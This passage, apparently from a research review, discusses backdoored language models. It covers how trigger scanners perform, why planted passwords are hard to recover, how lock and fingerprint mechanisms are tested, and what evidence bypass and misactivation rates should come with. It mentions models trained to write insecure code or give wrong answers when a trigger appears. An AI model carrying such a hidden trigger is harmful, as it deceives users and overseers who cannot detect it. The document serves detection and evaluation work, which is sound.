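3. It adds each candidate to ordinary prompts and scores the effect. A real trigger tends to draw little attention from the rest of the prompt, make the output more predictable and change what the model would normally write.
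4. It tests the ten best candidates to see whether any of them greatly changes the model's answers.

The scanner found a working trigger in 36 of 41 models that repeat a fixed phrase when triggered, and in 5 of 6 that write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. By the same calculation, the detection rate could be from about 74% to 95% for the fixed phrase and from 36% to nearly 100% for insecure code. The false alarm rate could be as high as 21%. The uncertainty is probably greater than these ranges suggest, because many of the models share the same base model and training data.

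Bullwinkel and colleagues also compared the scanner with two earlier detectors and found that both performed worse on their models than the original papers had claimed. The lock had likewise performed worse in its critics' tests than in its inventors' tests.

Haselhorst and colleagues' method of comparing internal activity suits triggers based on meaning, because prompts on related subjects stand out too. They don't expect it to find an arbitrary password from ordinary prompts, because a password has no related subjects. They also tried the Microsoft scanner on their own backdoor and found only weak signs of memorised training data. Each method may therefore find triggers that the other misses, but they warn that a clean result doesn't prove a model has no hidden behaviour.

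Knowing the hidden behaviour doesn't necessarily make its trigger easy to find. In *ContextBench*, Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) searched for passwords that made a model give wrong answers to science questions. They had the model's weights and knew which behaviour to look for. Their best method recovered the one-word password "flower" in 5.1% of attempts, and never recovered "blooming flower" or "lovely blooming flower". Changing one token at a time gives no sign of progress until the whole phrase is in place.

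A recovered trigger may also only approximate the real one. In Bullwinkel and colleagues' smallest model, a single token from a five-token trigger set off the behaviour about half the time. In one of the insecure-code models, the scanner found a working trigger that didn't resemble the real one. An approximate trigger is enough to show that a model has a backdoor, but not to measure its error rates. If a tester recovers part of a trigger and it works 60% of the time, the bypass rate seems to be 40%, even if the full trigger never fails. The tester might also count responses to the real trigger as misactivations.

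Owners could avoid the problem by giving an auditor the trigger, but the trigger becomes less secure as more people know it. Li and Kim note that an owner has to replace a fingerprint once a court case or public check has revealed its prompt. It may be safer to let outsiders test a second model trained the same way but with a different trigger.

### How much evidence should a security claim need?

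Li and Kim would treat any claim of protection based on a hidden trigger as "not secure by default" until tests show that the mechanism works, leaves normal performance intact, survives further training, takes few resources to install, resists altered prompts and attacks, and does not create new risks in use.

Li and Kim argue that a trigger can work well in a narrow test and still fail when prompts change, when someone trains the model further or when an attacker probes it. They are responding to the view that good benchmark results are enough, because proofs and exhaustive tests are often impossible in machine learning and researchers accept benchmark results for most other claims.

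How far a published rate can be trusted seems to depend most on who is likely to cause the failures. A benchmark of typical questions is a fair test of a lock that only has to stop people from reaching restricted material by accident. It can't support a claim about attackers, because they choose whichever prompt or opening works best, however rare it is in normal use.

Some failures don't show up in either error rate. Li and Kim trained a second fingerprint into a model that already had one, as a thief might do before claiming to be the owner. Both fingerprints then worked. Even if both had error rates of zero, the owner would need other evidence, such as a dated record from a trusted registry, to show which came first.

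Their position also has a weakness. They ask for rigorous and standardised evidence but set no acceptable bypass rate or minimum number of tests. Their own experiments omit margins of error and the sampling temperature, so they would probably not meet a strict standard. Still, the default seems reasonable for security, because trusting a broken lock is usually worse than testing one that works.

Others argue that cryptography and ordinary system controls should be used instead, and Li and Kim accept that these offer stronger guarantees. The argument for system controls is very strong for checking a key, because an ordinary program can compare two strings exactly, while a model only learns to tell them apart from examples.

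Liu and colleagues object that a filter outside the model may have to block a whole answer because part of it draws on restricted knowledge, even when the model could have answered from public knowledge alone. That is a reason to let the model help decide what to say, but not to make it check the key as well.

System controls are much less useful for a fingerprint, because whoever copied the model runs it and can remove any software around it. The evidence of ownership therefore has to be in the model itself or in the text it produces. System controls are also much less useful for locking a model whose weights are public, but a trained lock is weak there too, because anyone can train it away.

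### What to report with the two rates

Readers could judge a published misactivation or bypass rate much more easily if it came with:

- the activation condition, the output that counts as the behaviour, and how often the scorer makes mistakes
- the number of cases and errors behind each percentage, with an interval
- separate misactivation rates for ordinary, empty and near-miss prompts, with examples of each
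- the temperature, any other sampling settings, the maximum length and the number of answers per prompt
- the exact opening words in any prefill test, and whether the model seemed to notice that it hadn't written them
- the result of the same test on a model without the planted behaviour
- the model, its training data and settings, the number of separate training runs, and any further training before the test
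- whether the tester knew the real trigger or had to reconstruct it
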